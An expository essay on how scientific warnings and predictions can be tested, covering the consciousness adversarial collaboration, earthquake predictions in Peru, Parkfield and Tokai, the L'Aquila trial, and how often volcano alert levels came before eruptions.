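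*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports the results of an experiment whose planning began in 2018. Neutral teams showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in 34 epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull. They used a third of the scanner data to refine their methods, then filed the final plan and ran the tests on the rest.

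Both sides had agreed which results would count against them:

| Theory | Result that would count against it | What the teams found |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | The front of the brain does not carry information about both the type of picture and the direction it faces | It carried the type, but the direction appeared only weakly and with one method |
| Workspace | The front of the brain does not respond both when a picture appears and when it disappears | It responded when the picture appeared but not when it disappeared |
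| Workspace | The front does not briefly synchronise with areas specialised for faces or objects | The agreed measure did not detect the predicted synchrony, but a measure added later did |
| Integrated information | Adding data from the front makes it easier to tell what a person is seeing | It did not help |
| Integrated information | Activity at the back does not last as long as the picture | It did last, at a small number of sites |
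| Integrated information | Areas at the back do not stay synchronised while the picture is visible | They synchronised only briefly |

Ferrante and colleagues think the most serious problem for the workspace theory is the missing response at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared. In the main analysis, none of the 655 electrodes there showed the predicted pattern, although electrodes in visual areas did. The most serious problem they see for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchrony.

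### How the two sides took the results

The consortium presented the results at a conference in New York in June 2023. The New York Times (2023) reported that neither side was ready to concede. Dehaene was "quite happy", and Melanie Boly, speaking for integrated information theory, thought the results confirmed its predictions.

Dehaene later argued that the volunteers might never have consciously noticed the pictures disappearing, because it didn't matter for their task. This condition was already in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023), which predicted a second response only "if this offset is consciously detected". Both sides had approved the prediction, but the experiment did not measure whether people detected the offset, so nobody could check whether the exception applied.

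Tononi, Boly and their colleague Christof Koch blamed the lack of synchrony on sparse data. Doctors had placed the patients' electrodes for medical reasons, and only 12 were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front. So few electrodes met the registered standard for this test that the neutral team relaxed the standard, and the theory's supporters objected that the looser version was less relevant to their prediction. Their complaint is reasonable, but the researchers could have settled the matter beforehand by setting a minimum number of electrodes, like the plant scientist's minimum number of usable plots.

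Other critics doubted that the successes meant much. Joel Snyder, a psychologist, told The New York Times (2025) that other theories could have made the same predictions. If so, the likelihood ratio for a success would be close to 1. Ferrante and colleagues accept part of this criticism, and they designed the study more to challenge the theories than to confirm them. Defenders of the workspace theory make a related complaint in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, arguing that the theory's central predictions are about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, while every picture in this experiment was clearly visible.

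Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature* and has a theory of his own, saw no sign that the results had affected either theory. Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, had not expected the theorists to give up their ideas and thought the best hope was that other people would change their minds. Both sides have agreed to be tested again. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include supporters of both theories, sets out an experiment on monkeys and mice.

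The collaboration made it much harder to deny that particular predictions had failed. It did less to settle how much those failures mattered, because the two sides had no agreed way of combining the results into a single measure of support. If each side had recorded in advance how confident it was in its theory, and how confident it would be after each possible result, readers could at least have checked whether both sides changed their views as they had said they would.

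### What carries over to a warning

A clinical trial has a planned end date and a control group, and it usually needs a journal to publish it. Most warnings have none of these features, although whoever issues one can make up for some of the differences.

The end date is the easiest to supply, since a precursor prediction can have a deadline even if the hazard does not.

Replacing the control group is harder. Patients on a placebo show what happens without the treatment, and places without protection, such as the Southern Hemisphere in 1976, can serve the same purpose for a warning. But the warner cannot observe how often the precursor would appear if there were no hazard, and has to estimate it.

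The largest change in psychology came with registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and later checks that the authors followed it. Nobody can refuse to let a person issue a warning, and this difference probably matters a good deal. Someone who posts criteria for a warning on a website is closer to the psychologists who filed a plan that no one reviewed, and should expect readers to find vague wording and undisclosed changes. A funder or government department could take on the journal's role by asking for the criteria before it spends money on the warning. Neustadt and Fineberg had something like this in mind when they wrote that the Secretary would have to insist on answers to Alexander's question.

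But gatekeepers do not always use their power, as the rejected correction letters show. Goldacre and colleagues found the switched outcomes without the journals' help because they had a dated list and were willing to put hours into each trial. Critics of a warning are often motivated to do the same work, but they can do it only if the warner has named something specific enough to check. A warner who names several precursors should also say which is the primary one. Otherwise the warner can claim success on whichever precursor occurs, just as a heart researcher with a dozen outcomes could claim success on whichever one showed a benefit. Half of the heart trials could have been reported as a success on some outcome.

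A warner may learn before the deadline that the chosen precursor was poor, perhaps because a monitoring station has closed or a new study shows that the sign is common in false alarms. As with trials, the warner can change the test, but should announce the change before the result is known and keep the old version public.

A trial register keeps an entry for each abandoned trial, so others can count the registered trials that never reported results. Readers can count a warner's failed predictions in the same way only if the warner has kept every prediction on one public list, because a single dated statement doesn't show how many other predictions failed.

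## Earthquake precursors and the L'Aquila trial

For more than a century seismologists have looked for signs that a large earthquake is coming, and a few have named the signs and the dates in advance. Their results are useful for judging precursor predictions in general, because nobody can prevent an earthquake. Preparation can save lives, but if a predicted earthquake doesn't happen, the forecaster can't claim that preparation prevented it.

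### What a precursor has to do

In April 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy. The Italian government then asked ten geoscientists from nine countries to review how well earthquakes can be predicted. The group, called the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, published its conclusions in *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011).

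The commission uses "prediction" for a flat statement that an earthquake of a given size will, or will not, strike a given area within a given time. A "forecast" gives a probability instead. To support a prediction, a precursor must be **diagnostic**, meaning it indicates the place, time and magnitude of the coming earthquake with high probability and low error rates. It must appear before most large earthquakes and seldom appear without one.

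That second condition is very hard to meet because large earthquakes are rare. In one of the commission's illustrations, the long-term chance of an earthquake in a small area and period is 0.01%, and a burst of small tremors raises it to 1%. The tremors are strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 100, but alarms raised after every such burst would be false 99 times out of 100.

In the late 1980s an international association of seismologists invited researchers to nominate precursors for review. By 1994 its reviewers had considered 40. They rejected 31, couldn't decide on four, and put five on a preliminary list of significant precursors. Two of those five were each based on a single observation. The chair of the review wrote in 1997 that it wasn't clear anyone understood even the listed precursors well enough to use them for prediction. The commission reviewed later research on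 ground strain, groundwater, radon, electrical signals, heat seen from satellites, animal behaviour and patterns of small earthquakes, and found no diagnostic precursor.

Radon shows what usually goes wrong with proposed earthquake precursors. It is a radioactive gas that seeps from rocks containing uranium, and rocks release more of it when they fracture in the laboratory. One compilation lists 125 changes in radon linked to 86 earthquakes. The changes came hours to months beforehand, at distances of up to about 1,000 km, and the earthquakes ranged from magnitude 7.9 down to tremors too small to feel. With limits that loose, almost any change in radon will precede some earthquake somewhere. Only about 10% of the recorded anomalies came before an earthquake, and researchers have rarely counted the false alarms systematically.

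There may also be a physical reason for the failures. Before the L'Aquila earthquake, two laser instruments deep under a mountain 20 km away were measuring tiny deformations of the rock, and they recorded nothing unusual. Researchers calculated from this that any slip at the starting point before the rupture was less than one part in two million of the earthquake's eventual size. Results like this fit the idea that large and small earthquakes begin in much the same way, on a patch no more than a few tens of metres across, and that the final magnitude depends on how far the rupture happens to spread. If that is right, nobody could predict an earthquake's size from its beginning, even with perfect measurements.

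Foreshocks, the smaller earthquakes that precede a larger one, are the most promising sign, but nobody can tell a foreshock from an ordinary tremor until the larger earthquake has happened. Worldwide, only about 15% of main earthquakes follow a foreshock within ten days, 75 km and one unit of magnitude, so a lack of foreshocks is little reassurance that no large earthquake is coming.

The commission complains that few prediction schemes have been stated precisely enough to test. The three below were, at least in part.

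### Brady's earthquake in Peru

Brian Brady, a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, studied rock bursts, the sudden and often violent fracturing of rock in deep mines. He believed that a characteristic pattern of tiny cracks preceded them and that the same theory applied to earthquakes of any size. *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* (Hough, 2010) describes how he used this theory.

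After a magnitude 8.1 earthquake near Lima in 1974, Brady noticed that the aftershocks had died away abruptly and took this as a sign that a much larger earthquake was coming. In 1977 he predicted a magnitude 8.4 earthquake for late 1980. In 1978 he changed this to about magnitude 9.2, comparable to the largest earthquake ever recorded, in October or November 1981. William Spence of the US Geological Survey (USGS) supported him. Spence counted a 1979 magnitude 6.4 earthquake near the Mexican border as a success for another of Brady's forecasts, although Brady had named a region some 50 km to the north and a magnitude of about 7.

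In January 1981 the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, a US panel of experts, spent two days questioning Brady. Its members could not follow his theory, which by then drew on Einstein's equations, and kept asking him for something they could check. He eventually produced a simple equation in which the warning pattern lasted longer before larger earthquakes. The panel immediately saw that this conflicted with his own account, in which the pattern had lasted about eight years before a 1971 earthquake in California but had been going for only seven in Peru, where he predicted a much larger one.

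The panel said that nobody could rule out a major earthquake on any given day, but that nothing in Brady's data or theory supported the times, places and magnitudes he had predicted.

This did not calm people in Peru. Brady's own intermediate predictions finally ended the episode. His theory required large foreshocks. In March, The Christian Science Monitor's *An earthquake warning has been discounted* (1981) reported that the first of them had not occurred, that Brady thought activity was picking up, and that he would reportedly withdraw the prediction if no significant pattern had appeared by May. By April he was predicting a foreshock of magnitude 8.2 to 8.4 on 28 June, with the main earthquake to follow. In June Spence disavowed the prediction because an expected foreshock had not occurred. Brady stood by it but said he would withdraw it if the first of the large shocks did not come.

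John Filson, a USGS official, flew to Lima that week to reassure people. He found that property prices had fallen, that his hotel had about a third of its normal bookings, and that those who could afford it were leaving for the weekend. The response over the whole period seems to have been milder. Olson and Olson (2001), in *Socioeconomic reverberations of earthquake prediction*, found widespread anxiety but fairly modest changes in behaviour, along with a temporary rise in insurance cover.

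The earthquake predicted for 28 June did not occur. By then Brady had moved the date to 10 July, and Filson complained that it had shifted at least three times since May. Filson wrote that if Brady could keep moving the date, he would eventually be right and many people would believe his theories. Brady apparently began drafting a retraction on 9 July and sent it out on 20 July.

The predicted foreshock was a very good test of Brady's theory. The theory made it close to certain, and an earthquake above magnitude 8 near Lima on a particular day would otherwise be extraordinarily unlikely, so either result would have told people a great deal. But Brady weakened the test by letting the reported May deadline pass and repeatedly changing the later ones, and he never said how confident he was. Still, he named a result that would make him withdraw the prediction, and when it came he did so, about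 three weeks late. The predicted main earthquake was still weeks away, so his withdrawal spared Lima a further wait.

### The Parkfield window

Parkfield is a tiny settlement on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, argued that these were essentially the same earthquake repeating. The plates on either side of the fault move steadily, strain builds up on one stuck patch, and the patch breaks when the strain reaches a limit.

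The 1934 earthquake did not fit because it came about a decade early. Bakun and Lindh suggested that a smaller shock had triggered it, and left it out when they fitted a line to the other dates. The line put the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% range of 5.2 years on either side. Their model allowed earthquakes to come early occasionally but never late, so they expected the next one before 1993.

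The council that had rejected Brady's prediction accepted this one. It was the first prediction the council had ever approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*. Scientists covered the area with instruments, hoping to record whatever happened in the last days and hours before the earthquake.

The scientists also agreed in advance how they would act on the readings. Each of six monitoring networks had thresholds, and the combined readings set one of five alert levels. At the highest, level A, they would tell California's emergency office that there was a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. This is close to a complete commitment, with a defined signal, a deadline and a probability. The readings reached level A in October 1992, and no magnitude 6 earthquake followed. A USGS review the next year described the alert as a realistic fire drill.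 One miss is little evidence about whether 37% was the right figure, because even if it was, 63% of level A alerts would pass without the expected earthquake within 72 hours.

The window closed on 31 December 1992 without an earthquake. The expected magnitude 6 came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years late. The instruments were still running and recorded no warning in the rock's strain, its electrical properties or the speed of seismic waves through it. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable, and recommended improving estimates of where the ground would shake and how hard.

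The 2004 Parkfield earthquake matched the 1985 prediction in place and size, and CISN, the network that monitors California's earthquakes, concedes only that the timing clearly failed. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, are harsher. They argue that the earthquake differed in character from the one predicted, that a simple model with no repeating cycle would also have led people to expect an earthquake like it, and that the 1985 prediction was too vague in several respects to count as one. The difference in character matters because Bakun and Lindh had claimed that the same event kept recurring. The 1934 and 1966 ruptures both ran southeast after an identical foreshock 17 minutes earlier, but the 2004 rupture ran in the opposite direction.

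How much the miss should count against the theory depends on how confident Bakun and Lindh were. The text of their paper gives the 95% range, which is the figure most people heard. In an endnote, they warn that this range means little with so few earthquakes, and they report a separate estimate of 67% for an earthquake by spring 1993, compared with 31% if earthquakes struck at random at the same average rate. If the theory gave a 95% chance, a miss was about 14 times as probable under random timing as under the theory, and readers should have lost most of their confidence in the theory. If it gave 67%, a miss was only about twice as probable under random timing.

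The commission mentions a similar project in Turkey, also based on an expected repeat of earlier earthquakes. The large earthquake there came outside the predicted period and further west.

### Japan's Tokai warnings

The third test had the force of law. In 1976 the seismologist Katsuhiko Ishibashi compared the great earthquakes of 1854 and 1944 along the Nankai Trough, where one plate slides under another off Japan's southern coast. According to Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), he found that the section around Suruga Bay had not broken in 1944 and so was probably still under strain. Large earthquakes there seemed to come about 117 years apart, and the last was in 1854. The nearby Tokai region had Japan's biggest industrial area and the main transport routes between the country's cities.

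Two years later parliament passed a law to set up a warning system. The Japan Meteorological Agency monitored strainmeters, sensitive instruments in boreholes, for signs that the plate boundary had begun to slip slowly before breaking. A panel of experts would judge the readings, and the prime minister would then issue a warning. According to the seismologist Robert Geller, one of the system's best-known critics, this amounted to an alarm that the earthquake would hit within three days. From 2001 the agency made announcements in three stages, depending mainly on how many strainmeters showed an anomaly. Officials had planned what trains, shops, schools and offices would do at each stage.

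These criteria specified when to warn the public, but not when to conclude that the method didn't work. The Tokai earthquake didn't happen, so it couldn't test the method. Relevant evidence came from elsewhere in 2003, when a magnitude 8.0 earthquake struck off Hokkaido and the strainmeters and tiltmeters near its source showed nothing beforehand. Someone committed to the Tokai method could have said in 1978 that a great earthquake near good strainmeters, with no sign of slip, would count heavily against it. The system continued for 14 years after the Hokkaido earthquake. In 2016 the government was planning to extend the law to the whole Nankai Trough, although an editorial in The Japan Times (2016) objected that it had no scientific basis.

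The change came in August 2017, six years after the Tohoku earthquake. Kamaya (2019), in *New Information which will be issued for coming Nankai Trough Earthquake*, reports that a government committee found it difficult to predict the timing, place and size of a Nankai Trough earthquake "with high certainty". Ohtani and Tanihara (2023), in *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough*, describe the change as a move from "deterministic" to "uncertain" information. The agency now announces when a great earthquake has become relatively more likely than usual, without saying that one is coming.

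The main trigger is an earthquake that has already happened. If one of magnitude 8 or more breaks part of the plate boundary, the agency issues an alert, and people who would not have time to escape a tsunami leave their homes for a week. After a smaller earthquake of at least magnitude 7, it issues an advisory, and people check their supplies and stay ready to leave. The historical reason, according to a leaflet from Japan's Cabinet Office, is that the second half of the trough broke about 32 hours after the first in 1854 and about two years after it in the 1940s. A one-week alert would have covered only the 32-hour gap.

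The agency issued its first advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. Nothing unusual appeared over the next week, and the government lifted its call for special precautions at 5 p.m., according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Governor's Comments on Lifting the Special Caution Regarding "Nankai Trough Megaquake Advisory"*. In January 2025 the agency examined a slightly weaker earthquake in the same waters, found it was below the threshold, and issued no advisory.

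The quiet week in 2024 was almost no evidence for or against the advisory, though some people took it for a false alarm. The government puts the chance of a great Nankai Trough earthquake in the next 30 years at 60% to 90% or higher, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026). Spread evenly, that is roughly one in 1,700 to one in 700 for any given week. Even a tenfold increase would leave the chance at around 1%, so everybody should have expected a quiet week. The new system's claim is much weaker than the old one's, and it will take many more advisories to test it.

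### How testing centres keep score

Because a single forecast of this kind tests so little, seismologists have set up centres that run many of them side by side. According to the commission, researchers keep improving their methods, so the forecasts being tested keep changing. They also use different earthquake catalogues and magnitude scales, and then argue about whose method did better. The centres were meant to solve these problems.

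The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international partnership, fixes the region, the official source of earthquake data and the scoring method before each experiment begins. Researchers submit their models, preferably as working code. They may tune a model on past earthquakes, but those earthquakes don't count towards its score. Once the experiment starts, they can't change the model, and a testing centre runs the tests without them. In August 2009, four months after the L'Aquila earthquake, a centre in Zurich began testing forecasts for Italy, and researchers submitted more than 30 models.

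For probability forecasts, the usual score measures how probable the model made what actually happened. The centre divides the region into cells, and the model gives the number of earthquakes it expects in each. If the model expects λ earthquakes in a cell and *n* occur, the standard score for that cell, assuming that earthquakes occur independently, is:

log-likelihood = −λ + *n* × ln(λ) − ln(*n*!)

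The centre adds up each model's scores across the cells, and the model with the higher total wins. Suppose model A expects 0.5 earthquakes in the north and 0.1 in the south, while model B expects 0.3 in each. One earthquake strikes the north. Model A scores −1.29 and model B −1.80. The gap of 0.51 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favour of A. If the earthquake had struck the south, the ratio would have been 3 in favour of B. One earthquake is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates, and neither researcher can reinterpret a forecast once the numbers have been entered.

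Some models issue alarms rather than probabilities. The centre compares the share of earthquakes these alarms caught with the share of space and time they covered, giving more weight to places where earthquakes are common. Alarms covering a fifth of the weighted total should catch about a fifth of the earthquakes by chance. If they catch three fifths, the method has a gain of 3.

The weighting keeps forecasters from getting credit for predictions that are easy to get right. Anyone with a list of past earthquakes could predict that one above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy next year, and they would almost certainly be right. The commission calls such a prediction reliable but not skilful, because it does no better than the standard forecast.

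Proponents of alarm methods based on patterns of small earthquakes have tested them on future events for about 20 years. The methods beat the long-term averages by a factor of 2 to 4, but 30% to 70% of the alarms were false, and an alarm could last for months and cover an area the size of Switzerland. Critics also think the comparison forecast was too easy to beat. Models of how earthquakes trigger one another do better over short periods, and can raise the estimated probability by a factor of 100 or even 1,000 during a burst of activity. Even then, the chance of a destructive earthquake usually stays below 1% a day. Volcanologists, who also use alert levels, often have clearer signs to work with.

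An official who receives a forecast like that has to decide whether a probability below 1% justifies a precaution. As a starting point, the commission suggests taking a precaution if the probability of the disaster is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If a night in the car costs a family a thousandth of what it would lose if an earthquake struck while it was in a weak house, the precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. Evacuating a whole city for weeks costs far more and needs a much higher probability. The commission wants authorities to set such thresholds before a crisis, which the authorities in L'Aquila had not done.

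### The swarm at L'Aquila

In January 2009 the number of small earthquakes around L'Aquila began to rise. People felt many of them, and some schools evacuated their pupils. The national hazard map had shown since 2004 that the city lies in one of the most dangerous earthquake zones in Italy.

Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, had built his own radon detectors and was telling people that he could predict earthquakes. The commission found that at least two of his predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms, and it found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake. It interviewed him and wasn't convinced that his readings were connected with earthquakes. He had no set procedure for deciding what counted as an anomaly and had not published his results in a peer-reviewed journal. But his predictions frightened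 people, and so did a magnitude 4.1 tremor on 30 March.

The next day Italy's Department of Civil Protection convened its scientific advisers, the Major Risks Commission, in L'Aquila. In an earlier phone call, which investigators recorded, the head of the department, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public. The experts correctly concluded that there is no reason to treat a series of small earthquakes as a sure precursor of a strong one.

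Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, went much further in a television interview around the time of the meeting. He said the scientific community had told him there was no danger because the small earthquakes were continually releasing energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine.

The idea about energy was wrong. Each step up in magnitude releases about 32 times as much energy, so it would take roughly 2,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4.1 to release as much as one of magnitude 6.3. Earthquakes also cluster, so a swarm makes a large one more likely, though still improbable. The claim that the swarm was not a sure sign of disaster had turned into a claim that it was a sign of safety. The American panel avoided this mistake in 1981, when it rejected Brady's prediction without promising Peru that there would be no earthquake.

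Late on 5 April and shortly after midnight, two more tremors, of magnitude 3.9 and 3.5, shook the city. By local custom, many families would have spent the rest of the night outdoors after such shocks. Some stayed in, and relatives later testified that they did so because of the official reassurance. At 3:32 a.m. a magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck. It killed 309 people, injured at least 1,500, and left about 20,000 buildings destroyed or uninhabitable.

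### What the courts decided

Prosecutors brought manslaughter charges against seven men who had taken part in the meeting. They were De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers, including Enzo Boschi, the president of Italy's national geophysics institute. On 22 October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven over the deaths of 29 people and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested.

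In the written reasons he published in January 2013, Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, although newspapers around the world had reported that Italy convicted scientists for failing to do so. He held that the seven had a legal duty to assess the risk and inform the public, and had done both badly. In his view they had discussed the danger superficially, without properly considering what was known about the city's past earthquakes and fragile buildings, and had given out vague and reassuring information. He then found that this had caused deaths, because it led some people to give up their usual precautions.

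The last step was open to challenge because the court had to know why the victims had stayed indoors, and it had to rely on what relatives and friends remembered. The court also treated the experts and De Bernardinis as jointly responsible for a message that only some of them had given.

On 10 November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers. The judges held that the six's assessment should be measured against the science of the time, and that the six were not to blame for the reassuring message. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction because of what he had said in the interview. However, it convicted him for fewer of the deaths and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions on 20 November 2015.

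No court punished anyone for missing a precursor, and the only conviction upheld was for telling people they were safe when the science did not support that claim.

Thomas Jordan, who chaired the international commission, has argued that the advisers let Giuliani determine which question they answered. The public wanted a yes-or-no answer on whether a large earthquake was coming. Officials concentrated on refuting an amateur's prediction that one was, and ended up sounding as though they were ruling it out. They could instead have published a probability, compared it with the normal level, and said what further activity would lead them to advise people to sleep outside. The tremors on the last night might then have triggered advice that people already had. The same advice would probably have been a false alarm on most other nights, and officials would have had to say so beforehand.

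There is less evidence about how the case affected the way scientists speak. The day after the 2012 verdict, the physicist Luciano Maiani, then head of the Major Risks Commission, resigned along with other senior members, arguing that nobody could give the state calm advice under threat of prosecution. Three months later, after a series of tremors in the Garfagnana area of Tuscany, scientists told the authorities that further shocks were possible, mayors advised people to leave their homes, and thousands spent the night outside. No large earthquake came. Many Italians blamed the verdict for this caution. That is plausible, but a magnitude 4.8 earthquake had hit the area six days earlier, and some officials might have acted the same way without the verdict.

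The international commission released its advice to publish probabilities and fix thresholds in advance in October 2009, three years before the convictions, so the trial cannot explain that advice.

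## Volcano alert levels and how often they came before the eruption

Volcanologists had been using alert levels for decades when the commission on the L'Aquila earthquake urged seismologists to set thresholds in advance. Eruptions are easier to predict than earthquakes in one respect, because most require magma, or molten rock, to rise from several kilometres underground, and instruments can often track it.

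### What rising magma does

Magma cracks the rock around it, causing swarms of small earthquakes. It also takes up room, so the ground above swells. As the pressure on it falls, it gives off gases such as carbon dioxide. ESKP's *Volcanic Alert Systems* lists these signals as the basis for timely warnings. All three can have the same cause, so scientists can check one against another. For example, an earthquake swarm is more worrying if the ground is also swelling.

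Magma often stops before it reaches the surface. Some eruptions need no fresh magma, because hot rock or gas can turn groundwater to steam, which blows out the rock above. These explosions may give almost no warning.

### How an alert scale works

An alert scale sorts a volcano's condition into a few numbered or coloured levels. Winson, Costa and colleagues compared the scales of 11 countries in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (2014). They found that each level usually comes with some or all of the following: the signs scientists expect to see, a one-line description of the volcano's state, a rough time to eruption, and advice on which areas to avoid.

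Most alert scales describe current unrest without explicitly forecasting an eruption. In July 2026, for example, the USGS raised the alert level at Ahyi Seamount, an underwater volcano in the Northern Mariana Islands, after satellites photographed plumes of discoloured water. The agency said in its notice that without instruments nearby it was "unable to forecast or warn of impending eruptions", so the absence of an eruption would not make the alert wrong.

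On the five-level scale that scientists drew up for Pinatubo, in the Philippines, in 1991, level 3 meant that an eruption was possible within two weeks if the unrest kept growing, and level 4 meant that one was possible within 24 hours. Scientists declared level 3 on 5 June, level 4 on 7 June and level 5, for an eruption in progress, on 9 June. Officials widened the evacuation zone as the danger grew, and tens of thousands of people had left before the climactic eruption on 15 June, one of the largest of the twentieth century. Hundreds of people still died, many of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash, but without the evacuation thousands would almost certainly have died.

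Unlike most warnings, the Pinatubo scale included a deadline and a list of signs. But it gave no probabilities, so if June had passed without an eruption, the scientists could still have said that one had been possible.

Scales also differ in how much they leave to judgement. The Philippine institute later extended the Pinatubo scale to four other volcanoes and wrote separate criteria for each. But scientists everywhere still have to decide whether the readings amount to "intense" unrest, and they often also consider the consequences. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, ash columns were rising 7 to 10 km, but the agency had not yet declared its highest alert level because few people were in danger. It was waiting until the summit's lava dome was likely to collapse, so that the evacuation would match the risk.

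### The record for 194 eruptions

Winson and colleagues also checked how often the alerts came in time. They started with 291 eruptions and kept the 194 with complete records and an alert scale already in use. These took place at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. For each eruption, the team plotted the alert level from 30 days before it began until it ended.

| Result | What scientists did | Eruptions | Share |
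|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | Raised the level in steps, so that it was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 | 5% |
| Almost | Raised the level beforehand, but not to a high alert | 28 | 14% |
| Premature | Raised the level, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Too late | First raised the level after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
| Missed | Never raised the level | 75 | 39% |

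Only one eruption in 20 had a fully timely alert. Including the "almost" cases raises this to about one in five, which the team called "disconcertingly low".

The researchers counted false alarms separately. In a third of all alerts, which works out to about 59, scientists raised the level and later lowered it without an eruption. But the total includes 76 alerts that came only after an eruption had started, so they were not forecasts. Scientists raised the level before any eruption had started about 102 times, and no eruption followed in 58% of those cases.

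A raised level was still informative, because 42% of advance alerts preceded an eruption. If the records had covered all 60 volcanoes for the whole 24 years, the chance of a new eruption at a given volcano in an average month would have been about 1%. The true chance was higher because many of the records were shorter, but it was far below 42%, even allowing for alerts that lasted longer than a month.

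Whether the 59 alerts were mistakes depends on what the alert level was supposed to mean. Winson and colleagues count all of them as appropriate because reports from the time show unrest at the volcanoes, and on that basis 55% of alerts were appropriate. This is fair if the scale describes unrest, but far too generous as a measure of forecasting, because these alerts count as appropriate even though no eruption followed. The team also could not count the times when a volcano showed unrest, nobody raised the level and no eruption followed, so the record cannot give a full false alarm rate.

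Scientists raised the alert level before an eruption more often when the warning signs were stronger. They did so, at least partly, for about 30% of the larger eruptions. The rate was also higher at volcanoes with sealed vents (29%) than at those with open vents (15%), probably because magma has to break rock to get out of a sealed vent. But false alarms were also more common at sealed volcanoes, where they made up 42% of alerts, compared with 28% at open ones.

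Instruments also seem to matter. The share of timely or almost timely alerts was 14% at volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby and 43% at those with three or four plus equipment to measure ground movement and gas. The comparison is rough because the team knew only each volcano's most recent set of instruments, which may have been larger than the set in place when it erupted.

Winson and colleagues conclude that observatories worry too much about raising the level early, because 151 alerts came late or not at all and only five were premature. That comparison leaves out the 59 alerts that had no eruption, and some alerts of this kind can be very expensive. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe moved 73,000 people away from La Soufrière volcano for nine months, and the feared eruption never came. A later analysis found the evacuation justified given how uncertain the scientists were,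 but many people thought it had been unnecessary.

### Ontake: an eruption at the lowest level

Mount Ontake, in central Japan, erupted at 11:52 a.m. on Saturday 27 September 2014, with many hikers near the summit. The alert was at level 1, which was then labelled "Normal". According to the Cabinet Office of Japan, the Japan Meteorological Agency raised it to level 3 at 12:36 p.m. The eruption killed 58 people and left five missing.

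The Ontake eruption was a steam-driven explosion, and the clearest signs, in ground tilt and seismometer readings, came only about ten minutes before it. An earlier sign came on 10 and 11 September, when the agency's instruments recorded more than 50 volcanic earthquakes each day. The agency's criteria for level 2 at Ontake mentioned 50 or more in a day, but they were a guide to an overall judgement, and the agency stayed at level 1 because it saw no clear swelling of the ground.

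Level 2 would have told people to keep away from the crater, so an automatic rule would probably have saved lives that day. It would also have closed the summit at other times, when a burst of earthquakes faded without an eruption, and nobody can judge the rule without knowing how often that happens.

Bereaved families sued, and in 2022 a lower court refused them damages but found that officials had breached their duty of care. In October 2024 the Tokyo High Court overturned that finding and again rejected the claim, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths*. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in January 2026 (Kyodo News, 2026).

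The agency lowered the level to 2 in June 2015 and to 1 in August 2017. By then, level 1 meant that people should keep in mind that the mountain is an active volcano (The Japan Times, 2017). That is a better description than "Normal", which hikers could easily have taken to mean that the mountain was safe.

### Campi Flegrei: decades of unrest

Hundreds of thousands of people live in Campi Flegrei, a wide volcanic depression just west of Naples that last erupted in 1538. Between 1982 and 1984 the ground at the port of Pozzuoli rose by about 1.8 metres, and the authorities moved some 40,000 people out of the town. No eruption followed, and the ground sank. It began rising again in the mid-2000s, and in 2012 Italy's civil protection department raised the alert from green to yellow, the second of four levels.

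On 31 July 2026 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck Campi Flegrei, the strongest since the unrest returned. Sky TG24's *Terremoto ai Campi Flegrei* (2026) reported some damage and about ten minor injuries. The alert stayed at yellow, with no sign of an imminent eruption, according to Sky TG24's *Campi Flegrei, possono arrivare scosse più forti?* (2026).

The latest weekly bulletin, Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2026), appeared on 1 December. There were 102 earthquakes in the last full week of November, none above magnitude 2.4. The ground had been rising by about 10 mm a month since February and was roughly 33 cm higher than in January 2025. Carbon dioxide was escaping faster than usual at one site, and the observatory said a few more weeks of high readings would confirm an upward trend. It saw nothing to suggest a significant change in the short term.

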